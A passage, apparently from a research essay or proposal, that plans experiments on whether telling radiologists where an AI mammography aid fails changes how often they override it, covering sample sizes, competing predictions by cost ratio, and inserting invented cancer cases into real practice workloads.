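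That would give 400 readings of cancers the aid missed, or 100 for each version of the experiment. If radiologists find about half of these cancers, the researchers could estimate the description's average effect on that share to within about 10 percentage points either way, but the difference between its effects at the two cost ratios only to within about 20 points. Both margins would be somewhat wider in practice, because readings by the same person tend to be alike. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average effect would require four times as many readings. This may be one reason why nobody appears to have done the experiment, although Agarwal and colleagues did recruit 227 radiologists for their chest X-ray study.

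The competing accounts of how people respond to costly errors differ mainly in which of the aid's outputs radiologists should override more often.

| If radiologists... | At the higher cost ratio they override "clears" | At the higher cost ratio they override flags | The description's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| weigh probabilities and costs correctly | more often | less often | Mostly on "clears" in dense breasts, and dependent on the ratio and the price of a second look |
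| give costs too little weight | slightly more often | slightly less often | Similar at both ratios |
| trust themselves more when errors are costly | more often | more often | Smaller at the higher ratio, because they already override more |
| defer to the aid when errors are costly | less often | less often | Smaller at the higher ratio |
| take the warning as a judgment on the whole aid | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | More overriding of every kind, in fatty breasts too |

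Asking radiologists for a probability of cancer before and after they see the aid's output would show whether the description changed what they believed or only what they did. Stating a probability may itself make people more careful, so it would be better to ask only some of the radiologists.

A higher cost ratio in this design also means higher stakes, because a missed cancer costs more while a needless recall costs the same. Adding a group with a ratio of 30 but both costs tripled could separate the two. Radiologists in that group should ask for more second looks. If they also recalled more women outright, decision theory wouldn't justify that response to the higher stakes.

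Even a clear result would leave many questions open. Participants lose only points for a simulated miss, with no harm to a patient and no risk of a lawsuit. Four hours is too short to show whether radiologists stop noticing a warning they see 1,000 times a year. A finding about dense breasts might not apply to a weakness that is harder to recognize, such as marks in the wrong place.

The method Evans and colleagues used could answer some of this. They inserted 50 cancer cases into one practice's workload over nine months, so six similar practices could insert 300 in the same time, without waiting for 500,000 examinations. If the aid missed these cancers and only half of the radiologists had received a description of where it fails, comparing the two groups would show how the description affects ordinary work. Researchers couldn't assign cost ratios there, since most of the examinations would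 belong to real patients. But the radiologists would apply the ratio they use in practice, because they would learn that a case was invented only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.
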